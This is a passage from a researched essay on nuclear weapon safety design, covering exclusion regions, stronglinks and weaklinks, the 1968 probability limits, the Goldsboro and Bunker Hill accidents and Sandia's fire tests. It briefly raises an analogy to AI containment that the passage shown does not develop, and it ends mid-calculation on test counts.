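# Exclusion regions in nuclear warheads, and whether AI containment has an equivalent

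## What an exclusion region is

An exclusion region is a closed volume inside a nuclear warhead that holds parts needed to produce a nuclear explosion. A barrier around it keeps out energy that could activate those parts. Lightning, a fallen power line or current from a wrecked aircraft may reach the outside of the barrier without reaching the parts inside. The only intended way in for energy is through rugged switches in the barrier called stronglinks, which let it through only after receiving a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which supplies the arming, firing and safety systems of American nuclear weapons, developed the idea in the late 1960s and early 1970s after a series of accidents. Developers who confine an AI system to a restricted software environment face a related problem, because their barrier must also let something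 through.

A warhead contains fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It also contains high explosive, detonators that set it off, and a firing system that stores electrical energy and delivers it to the detonators. In the usual design, the high explosive surrounds the fissile component, called the pit, and compresses it. Because the sequence starts with electricity, safety engineers have most reason to worry about stray electricity.

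### Sealed pits and the loss of separation

Early weapons were safe because they were incomplete. Crews kept the fissile material in a separate capsule and inserted it only in preparation for an attack, often when the aircraft was already on its way. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), by two Sandia engineers, points out that such a weapon did not physically exist until somebody assembled it. When a bomber carrying a bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion because the nuclear material was not in the bomb. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), by an engineer who spent three decades working to prevent weapon accidents, calls this control absolute, as opposed to probabilistic. Stevens allows one exception, a person who deliberately inserted the capsule without authority,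 but that person would first have had to get it from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

Sealed-pit weapons ended the arrangement. Stevens dates them to the mid-1950s, while Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, dates them to the late 1950s. The factory seals the fissile material inside the high explosive, where it stays. The military wanted these weapons because they made better use of scarce fissile material, needed less maintenance and were ready at short notice. They also suited missiles, because nobody can realistically insert a capsule into a warhead during missile flight, as Wolfgang (2012) notes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*.

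The drawback was that every part needed for a nuclear explosion was now always inside one case. Donnell describes such weapons as "inherently operable". Safety could no longer depend on keeping a part out of the weapon, so the question became how likely a complete, working weapon was to go off by itself or in a crash.

### The region and its wall

Designers can no longer keep the fissile material away from the explosive. An exclusion region partly makes up for this by keeping energy away from the parts that would start a detonation. Donnell calls such a part a detonation-critical component, meaning any feature of the weapon whose failure makes a nuclear detonation impossible.

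Compatible energy is energy of a kind and amount that could operate one of these components, so what counts as compatible depends on the component. A current strong enough to charge the firing system is compatible with it, but a faint static discharge may not be. The exclusion region is the volume that contains no compatible energy, and the exclusion region barrier is the enclosure that keeps that energy out. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official U.S. Department of Defense handbook, uses "exclusion region" for the barrier itself. The Sandia papers use it only for the space inside, which is clearer because it distinguishes the barrier from what it encloses.

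Plummer and Greenwood write that the barrier blocks all forms of energy at levels that could cause a nuclear yield (the energy released by nuclear reactions) above a small threshold. Current American rules describe the approach more narrowly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, an order approved in August 2026, calls the whole approach "enhanced nuclear detonation safety" and describes it as an *electrical* isolation design. The narrower description fits the barrier's main purpose, which is to guard the electrical route by which the weapon is meant to fire.

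A crash or fire can also set off the high explosive directly, without the firing system. This happened to two bombs that fell at Palomares, Spain, in 1966; the explosions scattered radioactive material but produced no nuclear yield. A separate requirement, one-point safety, states that if the explosive starts to detonate at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the threshold must not exceed one in a million. The weapon must meet this limit without relying on any safety switch. The strong claims made for exclusion regions therefore apply to detonation through the firing system, and protection against a nuclear yield when the explosive is set off directly depends on one-point safety.

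### The trouble with a perfect barrier

Plummer and Greenwood's 1998 paper describes the central difficulty. A perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless, because a nuclear detonation cannot begin until some energy enters the region. Such a barrier would fail the first half of what people in the field call the "always/never rule", which says that the weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise.

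The barrier needs a controlled opening. Plummer and Greenwood's solution is to make the switch that controls the opening part of the barrier. When shut, the switch must block energy as effectively as the material around it, and on demand it must provide a path inward. Nobody can therefore assess the barrier separately from the switch, because thick metal around an ordinary switch protects only as well as the switch does.

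In the Sandia papers, the exclusion region contains the detonation-critical components, and a closed stronglink forms part of the barrier around them. The safety claim is that dangerous energy never enters the region. A common account gets this geometry wrong by placing the arming and firing electronics inside the region and the stronglink between the region and the detonators. On that account, dangerous energy may already be present in the region, and a single break downstream holds it back. The mistake is understandable, because the Department of Defense's handbook adds that a stronglink can also stop the firing system's output from reaching the detonators, and Plummer and Greenwood describe two weapons with a stronglink at the detonators. But those are additions to the general scheme.

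Real barriers have two defects besides the deliberate opening. According to Donnell, some energy always leaks through any barrier. A severe enough fire or impact will also melt or rupture any barrier.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's three design principles address these problems. One is isolation, the predictable separation of weapon parts from compatible energy. The barrier and its closed stronglinks provide this separation.

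Incompatibility means using energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident. The signal that opens a stronglink is a long, irregular pattern, unlike anything a damaged cable would generate. Designers also choose forms of energy that differ from those found around the weapon. Wolfgang gives 440-volt, three-phase power as an example of what to avoid, because it is a common commercial supply. Choosing unusual energy helps with leakage too. Once engineers know exactly what could operate the parts inside, they know what the barrier has to stop and how much of everything else it can let through.

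Inoperability is the predictable inability of a part to function. In an accident too severe for the barrier to withstand, some part needed for detonation must fail permanently before the barrier does. Wolfgang compares this part to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to give way long before the steel sprinkler head softens. Donnell takes "predictable" to mean certain to happen, based on properties that engineers can identify, analyse, test and control, such as a material's melting point.

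Wolfgang ranks isolation "first among equals" because the other two principles support it. Incompatibility keeps the opening in the wall from defeating it, and inoperability limits how long the wall has to last. Donnell gives two further reasons why every design needs isolation. The weapon must not fire through its intended pathway until someone with authority orders it, and a sealed-pit weapon also needs protection against energy that bypasses that pathway. Capsule weapons could rely less on isolation because they were inoperable until the crew inserted the capsule. A sealed-pit weapon is operable when it leaves the factory, so it depends on isolation from that day on.

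Together, the principles yield the standard that Sandia calls assured safety, which requires compatible energy to stay away from the weapon's detonation-critical components until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable. In any accident that breaches the barrier isolating those components, the weapon must become permanently inoperable before the breach. If the barrier holds, the standard is met even if the weapon still works.

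This standard is appealing because it does not depend on a list of accidents. Donnell asks for a design that is safe even in scenarios nobody foresaw, and two events can keep their required order in those scenarios too. Whether they do in a given weapon is an engineering question, and Donnell concedes that some aspects of every design fall short of the perfection that "assured" implies.

### Stronglinks and weaklinks

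A stronglink is the switch in the barrier. Plummer and Greenwood divide it into a driver that supplies motion, a discriminator that checks the incoming pattern, an element that opens the path for energy, and a monitor that shows the switch's state. Plain electric current can run the driver, so the discriminator sits between the driver and the path to prevent current alone from opening it. The pattern often has twenty-four steps, and most stronglinks allow a single attempt, so one wrong step locks the mechanism. Engineers kept these devices mechanical because mechanical parts behave predictably, and made them rugged enough to survive shock, vibration, fire and strong electromagnetic fields up to specified levels. A weapon typically has two stronglinks. One responds to a pattern expressing human intent, which the weapon cannot store and a person must enter. The other responds to a pattern that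 a sensing system supplies when the weapon goes through the motions of its intended flight. The two use different patterns and generally different mechanisms, so a flaw in one is less likely to exist in the other.

A weaklink is a part that the weapon needs for detonation and that fails early and irreversibly in an accident. Designers often use the capacitor that stores the electrical energy for firing the detonators, and make it from materials with a low melting point. A jet-fuel fire then ruins the capacitor while the stronglinks and barrier are still intact. This works best when the weaklink sits beside the stronglink, so that both are exposed to the same heat. Plummer and Greenwood admit that early designs did not always achieve this, and that a local hot spot could have compromised a stronglink before the capacitor failed. A weaklink must also survive decades of storage and ordinary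 handling, or the weapon will not work when ordered, which limits how fragile designers can make it.

### The 1968 limits and the four-pound threshold

The limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation come from a letter of 14 March 1968 by Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, the body through which the Pentagon dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission. In normal environments, the expected conditions of storage, transport and service, the weapon must remain fully reliable, and the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, the weapon need not work but must stay safe, and the limit is one in a million per accident or exposure. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. The Department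 of Energy's 2026 order keeps both figures.

Stevens explains why Walske wanted two numbers. Earlier requirements typically gave a probability of one in a million without stating whether it applied per weapon, per year or per stockpile. Walske saw that a critic could read it as the risk per weapon. With about 10,000 weapons, the national risk would then be 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a hundred, which no politician could defend. The Sandia designers had meant one in a million per accident. That definition didn't cover everyday conditions, so those needed a separate limit of one in a billion per weapon lifetime, which reduced the risk across 10,000 weapons to one in 100,000.

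These limits are design requirements, and Donnell writes that no number of destructive tests would be enough to confirm them, given the range of possible accidents. The case that a design meets them rests on analysis of the parts and of how independent layers combine.

Both limits need a definition of "nuclear detonation". For safety purposes, American officials count an event as a nuclear detonation when nuclear reactions release, almost instantly, at least as much energy as the explosion of four pounds (about 1.8 kilograms) of TNT. Energy from the warhead's own high explosive does not count towards the total. This threshold gives engineers a figure to calculate against, and the barrier must keep out energy that could cause a yield above it. The threshold is older than the Walske letter; Stevens quotes it from a 1963 requirement on one-point safety. Wolfgang includes it in the Walske limits,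 but the text of the letter that Stevens reproduces refers only to a "premature nuclear detonation".

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Everything so far concerns accidents. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's order, an unauthorised act falls under nuclear explosive safety when the person meant no harm, as with a slip or a forgotten step. It falls under "use control" when it is both deliberate and malevolent. Use control has its own equipment, such as the permissive action link, a lock that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. It also has its own directive, the department's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

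Engineers choose a stronglink's pattern because fires, short circuits and lightning are very unlikely to produce it. They put the odds of accidental generation at far less than one in a million. Those odds don't apply to a person who has learned the pattern, so Plummer and Greenwood's comparison of a stronglink to a combination lock can mislead.

The Walske limits have no counterpart for sabotage or theft because, according to Stevens, the risk of deliberate misuse depends on the threat and nobody can meaningfully give it a probability. An adversary, unlike a fire, can study the design and plan around it. The government's requirements for accidents include published probabilities. For use control, it sets classified delay times and requires periodic reassessment of the protections as threats and technology change.

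## From the Goldsboro accident to the exclusion region, 1961 to 1972

U.S. sealed-pit weapons built in the 1950s and 1960s had no exclusion region. Their designers relied on open switches and well-separated wires. Sandia's engineers came up with the idea of the closed barrier in 1969, after an accident in North Carolina and a failed attempt at computer analysis had badly weakened the case for the older method. Fire tests over the next three years weakened that case further.

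### Open switches and 28 volts

A typical safety switch of the 1950s was a pair of metal contacts separated by an air gap that firing current could not cross. Plummer and Greenwood explain that small motors, powered by the aircraft's 28-volt supply, drove most of these switches. On a bomb, the crew controlled the ready/safe switch this way. Other switches took their energy from the weapon's flight, such as a missile's acceleration. Engineers also spaced circuit paths widely and ran the critical cables away from the others.

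Del Olson, then Sandia's chief manager for nuclear safety, made the case for this method in principles he wrote for an October 1961 report, which Stevens reproduces. Several components should stand between the energy source and the detonators, each responding to a different, independent condition. A 28-volt battery could not fire the detonators until something converted its energy to high voltage, and the detonators needed far more energy than most stray signals carry. To fire them, an accident would therefore have to produce several unrelated events, some in the right order.

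Officials drew confident conclusions from such arguments. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited "four separate control mechanisms" and called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. A 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, put the risk of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error. Carlson was less comfortable than the Joint Chiefs. The study concluded that weapons kept ready for use could not be absolutely safe, so safety was a matter of "playing percentages".

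The percentages depended heavily on the assumption that the safety devices would fail independently. Suppose a bomb has four safety devices, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing in a crash (the numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is one in a trillion. If a single event, such as the aircraft breaking up, makes three of them fail, only the fourth device is left and the chance is one in a thousand.

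The 28-volt signal was also a weak point, because a damaged aircraft could easily supply it. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how loose wires or a short circuit could power the motor, close the switch and then send current through the contacts. A crew member could also operate the switch by bumping the control or playing with it out of boredom.

They also assumed that in a burning weapon, soldered joints would melt and leave open circuits, and a fault to ground, meaning a short circuit to the weapon's metal frame, would disable the firing system. Analysts fed these assumptions into probability tables and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Plummer and Greenwood judge that some of the assumptions had no technical basis and were "grossly misleading". They wrote that engineers were expecting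 the accident to manufacture a safety device out of charred insulation or melted solder. Analysts also modeled only one kind of damage at a time.

Sandia found and fixed individual faults. In 1962, while checking whether radio and radar transmissions could trigger small explosive devices inside weapons, its staff found that one of these devices was the main safety device between the high-voltage batteries and the firing capacitors of the B27 bomb. According to Stevens, the bombs went into inert storage while designers replaced the device with a relay. Such fixes each addressed one part and one threat, and did not change the general method.

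### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up in the air. It was flying airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers aloft around the clock. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each yielding about four megatons, separated from it between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. One came down on its parachute and suffered little damage. The other fell free and broke apart in a waterlogged field. Five of the eight crew survived.

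The best-known assessment is an October 1969 memo by Parker Jones, who supervised a nuclear safety division at Sandia. It became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. Jones was correcting a popular account of the accident and found several errors in it, including an exaggerated yield, but he agreed with its main point. In Weaver's summary of the memo, the bomb that landed by parachute had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth was a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

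In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie that describes the sequence of events. Each bomb had a manual arming pin that had to be pulled out sideways, and a cord ran from the pin to the cockpit so that the crew could do this in flight. As the aircraft twisted apart, the distortion of the bomb bay pulled the pin from one bomb and armed its pulse generator, which began to supply internal power when the bomb fell away. The pressure-sensing switches then operated, the parachute opened, the timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch delivered the firing signal, but the ready/safe switch was still open and blocked it.

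Weaver's phrase "damaged or activated" covers two kinds of failure that need different remedies. The pin came out because the airframe moved in a way its designers had not allowed for, and better hardware could prevent that. The pressure switches, timer and crush switch worked as designed, because the bomb was falling from an aircraft. No improvement to a pressure switch would let it distinguish an accidental drop from an intended one. Donnell makes the same point, that an accident may mimic the weapon's normal flight. Devices that respond to flight are therefore poor protection against accidents that begin with a fall.

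Later accounts qualify Jones, though none overturns the main finding. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, an engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed. That is partly fair, since the switch was there to stop a firing signal and did so. But the same film mentions "30-some" incidents in which a ready/safe switch had operated inadvertently, and Jones too cited weapons that had flown with the switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error. Neither source gives the total number of flights or switches, so these incidents can't be used to calculate the odds that the Goldsboro switch would have been closed. They do show that the last protection was a type of switch with a record of failure.

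The second bomb's parachute never opened, so the timer did not start the high-voltage battery, and the weapon was not close to detonating. But Sandia's analysts found that the impact had turned the indicator drum of its ready/safe switch to "armed", while damaging contacts that had to be intact for the bomb to detonate. The National Security Archive at first thought this bomb had come closer to detonating than the other, but corrected itself two days later after hearing from Schlosser. The accident still showed that the shock of a crash could move the same kind of switch that had prevented a thermonuclear explosion in the other bomb.

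The sources are also unclear about which switch it was. The Archive identifies it as the T-249, a control box fitted in bombers. Brodie refers to a "cockpit-controlled" ready/safe switch, and ground impact could hardly have turned the drum of a switch that stayed in the aircraft. Most likely, the T-249 was the crew's control and the switch that held was inside the bomb.

The sources also disagree on a smaller point, whether the conventional explosive in the second bomb detonated on impact. Brodie states that it did. Sandia's field report, *Accident Report of B52G Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base North Carolina* (1961), records no detonation of either weapon, and the official account agrees. The field report dates from the month after the crash and is the better authority. The early documents support Jones on the central point. Two Sandia reports from February 1961, published in fuller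 form by the National Security Archive (2022), both attribute the absence of a detonation to the switch being in its safe position.

Sandia already knew about the problem with the pins. According to Stevens, it had designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to the accident, and kits were on their way to the Air Force when the bomber crashed. After the crash, all bombs of this type were taken off deployed status until the modification was complete. Stevens adds that the safety community had no procedure for checking whether such changes reached the weapons on time. The modification fixed the specific fault, but the ready/safe switch still worked on 28 volts and the other devices still could not detect that a fall was accidental.

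### Bunker Hill, December 1964

An accident on the ground exposed a different gap in the old analysis. On 8 December 1964, B-58 bombers were taxiing during an alert exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana. According to the official account that Donnell reproduces, one of them turned onto an icy runway behind another aircraft that was increasing power. The jet blast, the ice and the bomber's own thrust caused it to leave the taxiway. Its left landing gear ran over a light fixture, grazed a concrete light base and struck a concrete electrical manhole. The aircraft caught fire, and parts of all five nuclear weapons on board burned. Contamination did not spread beyond the immediate area.

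Donnell concludes from this accident and Goldsboro that fire, crushing, shock and unintended electricity may all occur in one accident. Designers should assume that they happen together, or one after another in the worst possible order. The order matters because one kind of damage can remove the protection an analyst was counting on against the next. For example, a fire calculation might assume that two cables stay an inch apart until the solder melts, but it no longer applies if a collision has already pressed them together.

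The official account of Bunker Hill describes a collision followed by a fire, but does not report how the weapons' circuits behaved. Stevens, who was at Sandia at the time but took no part in the investigation, recalls no particular concern there about what the accident implied for weapon hardware.

Official guidance still reflected the old thinking in 1967. An article that year by Sandia staff for the Air Force's nuclear safety directorate listed ten design guidelines, one of which called for "unique arming signals". Stevens explains that this meant the weapon should sense an environment unique to delivery. Goldsboro had already shown that a fall from a bomber was not unique to delivery.

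### A department with a bet to win

In 1966 Bob Peurifoy, a department manager at Sandia, began a series of exchanges on safety and proposed switches that would respond only to a special signal and ignore plain 28-volt current. "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", a paper by Tom Brumleve, a staff member at Sandia's California site, pointed out that many more people worked on making sure weapons would go off when ordered than on making sure they would stay safe. Managers recalled the copies and kept only one on file. Stevens found the paper's tone accusatory but credits Brumleve with starting the debate that followed.

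In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four bombs crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland. In February Jack Howard, a Sandia vice president, called what Stevens believes was the laboratory's first management review of nuclear safety. The Pentagon issued the Walske limits in March, and in July Sandia created a nuclear safety department with Stevens in charge. As Stevens remembers it, the department would improve safety by orders of magnitude within about two years or disband. He saw this as a kind of bet but isn't sure that anyone else did.

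Sandia was also working on Project CRESCENT, a study for an "accident-proof" bomb that ran from 1968 to 1970. Engineers tried enclosing the critical parts in a hard, insulated case to keep even the conventional explosive from going off in a crash. The case would have added several inches to the bomb's diameter, with a matching increase in weight, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would accept it. The electrical work proved more useful. It produced a ready/safe switch that responded only to a train of pulses, along with aircraft equipment to send them. This addressed the weakness of the 28-volt signal but did not prevent energy from bypassing the switch.

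### HOTPOINT and the number of ways to fail

If engineers could list every way in which a weapon's circuits might fail dangerously, they could block each one, or at least add up the probabilities. In 1961 Sandia hired an outside firm, Mathematica, to write a computer program for a related problem, and by late 1964 George Ellison at Sandia had set up a parallel project inside the laboratory. Both programs were to solve reliability equations, including the chance that devices protecting the delivery aircraft would operate too early. Ellison tested the Sandia program on an imaginary kitchen stove, and the exercise was named HOTPOINT after a brand of cooker. Even the stove was too complicated for the code and computers of the day to analyse in any depth.

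After 1968 the new department adapted this work to safety. An electric stove was practical to use because an outside contractor could study its wiring without handling classified drawings. Stevens considered its switching functions reasonably representative of those in early American nuclear weapons. The staff ran a version of the program on Sandia's fastest scientific computer to estimate how many failure paths they would have to consider. Preliminary runs gave a number so large that Stevens calls the task "clearly impractical".

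A hypothetical circuit shows how such numbers arise. If it has fifty separate conductors, any two of which could touch, there are 50 × 49 ÷ 2, or 1,225, possible short circuits. Two of these can occur together in 749,700 combinations, and three in about 306 million. These totals leave out broken wires, the order of events, and whether each fault supplies current or cuts it off. A circuit diagram is little help because it shows only the intended connections.

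HOTPOINT is limited evidence because it was a rough calibration using a stand-in circuit, and a faster computer would have got further. But each path also needed a probability, and more computing power would not have made those probabilities better supported. Stevens had watched military contractors present safety estimates with odds of one in ten billion or longer, which no body of accident data could have supported.

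The department still encouraged the use of fault trees to lay out the logic of a design, and Stevens regarded Sandia's program as the best tool in the country for solving them. But the department rejected safety cases that depended on the final probability. Stevens and a counterpart at the California site agreed not to attach any probability estimates to nuclear safety analyses.

### When insulation conducts

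From 1969 to 1972 the department and several of Sandia's materials groups heated, burned and overloaded the ordinary materials used in weapon electronics. They originally wanted to produce a handbook describing how each material behaved in severe accidents, much as engineering manuals do for everyday conditions. Stevens later called this aim naive. For the first two years the researchers mostly tested bare samples, such as the plastic coating on copper wire. They then tested complete circuit boards embedded in protective plastic.

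By early 1972 they had found that every combination of circuit board and plastic they tested had a range of temperatures and heating times in which engineers should expect short circuits. In Stevens's words, the result "shattered the image of order" that circuit diagrams convey. The short circuits were caused by charring. The plastics used as insulation are organic, and when they decompose without oxygen they leave behind carbon, which conducts electricity. The Kepler curve, named after Glen Kepler, the manager whose department did the work, plots the electrical resistance of a typical insulator against temperature in an oxygen-free environment. As the material decomposes, its resistance drops to a low level, and the change is irreversible.

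Within the range that the tests identified, heat could create new circuits by turning the material between the conductors into a conductor. Designers had expected the opposite, that heat would break circuits by melting the solder. The wide spacing used in the 1950s therefore offered less protection than it seemed to if plastic filled the gaps.

Another test undermined the assumption that a fault to ground would disable the system. Engineers passed a very high current through the ground circuit of an embedded board, then cut away the plastic. They found that the current had charred the insulation and splattered metal, leaving conductive paths between circuits that were meant to stay separate.

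The board came from the W72, a nuclear warhead for the Walleye guided bomb that had just finished development. The factory had made about five for the stockpile. Sandia's managers immediately urged the Atomic Energy Commission to stop production and recall the warheads, which the military had received but not yet deployed. Designers added electrical fuses to the recalled warheads and to later production to cut off any very high current. Stevens counts this as at least the fifth time that the weapons laboratories had admitted a fault in one of their own designs and taken the weapon out of service.

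The department also used the ruined hardware to persuade people. According to Weaver, it assembled a "burned board room" to show Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials how circuit boards, wires and switches had behaved. The National Security Archive reports that senior officials reacted angrily to a later "Burned-Board Briefing" because they saw it as a challenge to their management of the stockpile.

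### A different question

Stevens describes the new approach as a change from asking how the system would behave in a fire to asking whether it would behave as engineers had predicted. Answering the first question requires knowing everything a fire might do to every part, whereas the second concerns only a few parts, whose response the designers choose in advance.

The result was what Stevens calls the "simplifying notion" of weaklink, stronglink and exclusion region. According to Stevens, the department had conceived it by mid-1969, published it within Sandia by spring 1970 and formally briefed the Defense Department on it by late 1970. Staff from the Pentagon's atomic energy office heard about the work on accident conditions during a visit to Sandia that November.

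These dates don't fit the sequence in Weaver's short history, where the engineers discover the burned boards and then, within two years, devise the new philosophy. In Stevens's account, the idea was in place before the work on embedded boards had begun, and it began with the realisation, by early 1969, that no one could solve the equations for a practical circuit in an accident. The Jones memo, dated October 1969, also came too late to have inspired it. The fire tests mattered because they ruled out the main alternative, which was to learn how damaged circuits behave and design around that behaviour. Stevens was writing decades later about a department he had run, and he could not find the original guidelines, so his list of them relies on memory. His dates for the idea are better supported, because he cites the internal publication and the briefing.

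The barrier makes most of the analysis unnecessary. Engineers can assume that any wire outside the exclusion region may touch any other, and that any signal may reach the wall at any time. Plummer and Greenwood state that the design is meant to stay safe even when premature signals appear at the input to the region. In the fifty-conductor example, nobody needs to examine the 306 million combinations if all fifty conductors are outside the region and none can deliver dangerous energy through the wall. Engineers still need to examine the wall, its openings and whether the weaklink fails in time.

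The barrier must surround the critical parts on every side. Without a complete barrier, a safety switch blocks only the electrical path shown on the diagram, and charred plastic or a displaced cable can create another path around the switch. With a complete barrier, a new path that forms outside still ends at the barrier.

The approach still requires somebody to show that the chosen parts respond as predicted, and a mistake about one of them now matters more because so much depends on it. Stevens's answer was to make the predictions easy to challenge. The designers would put the safety hardware on a table, state how each item would behave in normal and accident conditions, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. A claim that a particular capacitor fails below a particular temperature is much easier to test than a claim that a whole weapon has one chance in ten billion of detonating.

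The hardware also could not protect a weapon if its users bypassed it. The B61-5 bomb later carried a switch that needed the special signal, but the ageing F-4 aircraft assigned to carry it for NATO could not send that signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to enter the signal on the ground as late as practical, when they entered the code that authorised use. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert with one of their two safety features disabled.

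The new thinking faced an early test in 1972 over the Army's Safeguard system, which used nuclear-armed missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. In May a safety committee found that the Army's arming equipment would not prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. The Army appealed to Carl Walske in July with a numerical estimate of the risk. Stevens said the estimate might be valid for normal conditions, but that Sandia's research suggested the hardware would behave unpredictably in an accident. Walske ordered a special assessment. Jack Hickman of Stevens's department then found that a single fault could fire the launch circuits of the Sprint, one of the system's two missiles.

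Engineers corrected that fault and others, but there were some conditions they could not predict or fix before the system was due to enter service. For those, they returned to separation, the method that had protected the capsule weapons. Safety rules barred crews from connecting the warhead to the Army's arming equipment until the finished missile was about to go into its silo.

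## A worked example: a warhead touched by a power line, then caught in a fire

Wolfgang's 2012 paper describes an imaginary warhead in three situations: ordinary handling, contact with a fallen power line, and the same contact while a fuel fire burns around the warhead. The drawings are "strictly notional" and do not represent any American weapon. They show which parts of the design still keep the warhead safe as an accident gets worse, and Wolfgang gives a probability for each stage.

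### Normal handling

The notional warhead has a heat-resistant layer on the outside. Inside that layer, the underside of the shell is the exclusion region barrier, which keeps electricity out. Signals from the missile enter through an opening and reach three switches in a row. One is a plain on/off safety switch. The other two are stronglinks, which Wolfgang draws as a combination lock and a padlock. The warhead can fire only if a weaklink, drawn as an ice cream bar, is also intact.

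Wolfgang gives each switch a probability of no more than one in a thousand of letting energy through too early. A switch that still blocks energy when a real order arrives has also failed, but Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, counts that as a loss of reliability, not safety.

In normal handling all three switches work, and energy can get in only if all three let it through. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion, which is the Walske limit for a weapon's lifetime. The weaklink adds no safety at this stage, because it has to stay intact for the weapon to work.

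The limits are looser once an authorised attack is under way and the switches open on purpose. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, lists a limit of one in a thousand for a bomb and one in ten thousand for a warhead. These limits seem to cover the flight until the firing system arms near the target.

### A fallen power line

Suppose a crash during transport brings a live power line down on the warhead. Wolfgang assumes that the crash has also damaged the on/off switch and that current can bypass it. American designers make the same assumption about real weapons. According to Darby, they qualify three safety subsystems for normal conditions but only two of them for accidents. In the safety case, they therefore don't rely on the third subsystem in any crash, even one it would survive.

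The two stronglinks still work. They stay shut because the current does not carry the patterns that open them, and the metal shell keeps the current out everywhere else. Both stronglinks would have to fail for energy to get in, and the probability of that is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is the Walske limit for an accident.

The weaklink is intact, so the warhead could still detonate if the right energy reached the right parts. Assured safety permits this as long as isolation holds, but isolation is the only protection left at this stage.

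### The same accident with a fire

Now fuel from the vehicle ignites and the fire heats the stronglinks. Wolfgang writes that at some point they go from an assured one-in-a-thousand chance of failure each to an "unknown but lesser safety level". Engineers cannot predict how a softened stronglink will behave, so they stop claiming that it provides any protection. If the power line is still live, they can no longer promise that its current will stay out of the exclusion region.

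The weaklink should have failed long before then. Wolfgang calls this the "thermal race" and adds that the weaklink must win it in every weapon. Donnell's 2011 slides illustrate it with a weaklink capacitor that fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and a stronglink that fails at 1,100°F (about 590°C). Until the capacitor fails, the weapon may still work, but the stronglink isolates it. Once the capacitor fails, the weapon is permanently inoperable, and the stronglink is still intact. At 1,100°F, isolation may be lost, but any energy that gets in can't set off the weapon because it no longer works.

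The barrier therefore has to outlast only the capacitor, not the fire.

If the order were reversed, the weapon would still work for a period while energy could reach its critical parts. No other layer covers that period, however short, so the weaklink must always fail first. The two failure temperatures alone cannot guarantee this, because a fire can heat one side of a weapon faster than the other. Donnell's diagram therefore assumes the worst-case direction for the fire.

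Sandia analysts Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2006), in *Probability of loss of assured safety in temperature dependent systems*, derive the probability that the stronglinks fail before the weaklinks have disabled the system. Later work by Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, in *Margins associated with loss of assured safety*, measures the margin as the time at which the stronglinks fail minus the time at which the weaklinks fail. A loss of assured safety would not by itself cause a detonation, since energy would still have to reach the right parts and operate them. The calculation is cautious because it counts every case in which the stronglinks fail first as a failure, whether or not a power line is present.

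Wolfgang also gives one in a million for the fire, but the paper does not derive the figure. It cannot come from multiplying the failure probabilities of the two stronglinks, which can no longer be relied on, and the drawing has only one weaklink. The figure depends on confidence that one material will fail before another.

### Multiplying the layers

Designers split the task between subsystems because one in a thousand is a far easier target than one in a million. For two failures, A and B, the general rule is:

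P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. It equals B's overall probability of failure only if A's failure doesn't change B's chance of failing. Suppose each stronglink fails once in a thousand accidents, but when one fails, the other has a one in ten chance of failing. The joint probability is then one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the limit, even though each stronglink meets its own target.

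Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, defines two states as independent when the occurrence of one gives no information about the likelihood of the other. Independence is hard to demonstrate because it is an absence of information. Brewer contrasts weapon accidents with coin tosses and card games, which have fixed and known rules, whereas nobody has comparable rules for what a crash can do.

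With the power line alone, multiplying the two stronglinks' one-in-a-thousand figures is plausible because the current damages neither stronglink. The figures can no longer be multiplied once there is a fire, because it is a shared cause that can damage both stronglinks at once. The weaklink is there to cover this case.

### Why testing cannot prove the number

Suppose engineers test a stronglink n times under accident conditions and it never fails. If its true probability of failure were exactly one in a thousand, the chance of n passes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 50% confidence that the stronglink meets its target, they need enough tests to bring that chance down to one half:

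0.999ⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693

Brewer's slides round this to 700. It is a low standard of proof, because a stronglink exactly on the limit would have an even chance of passing every test. The same formula gives the number of tests for stricter claims:

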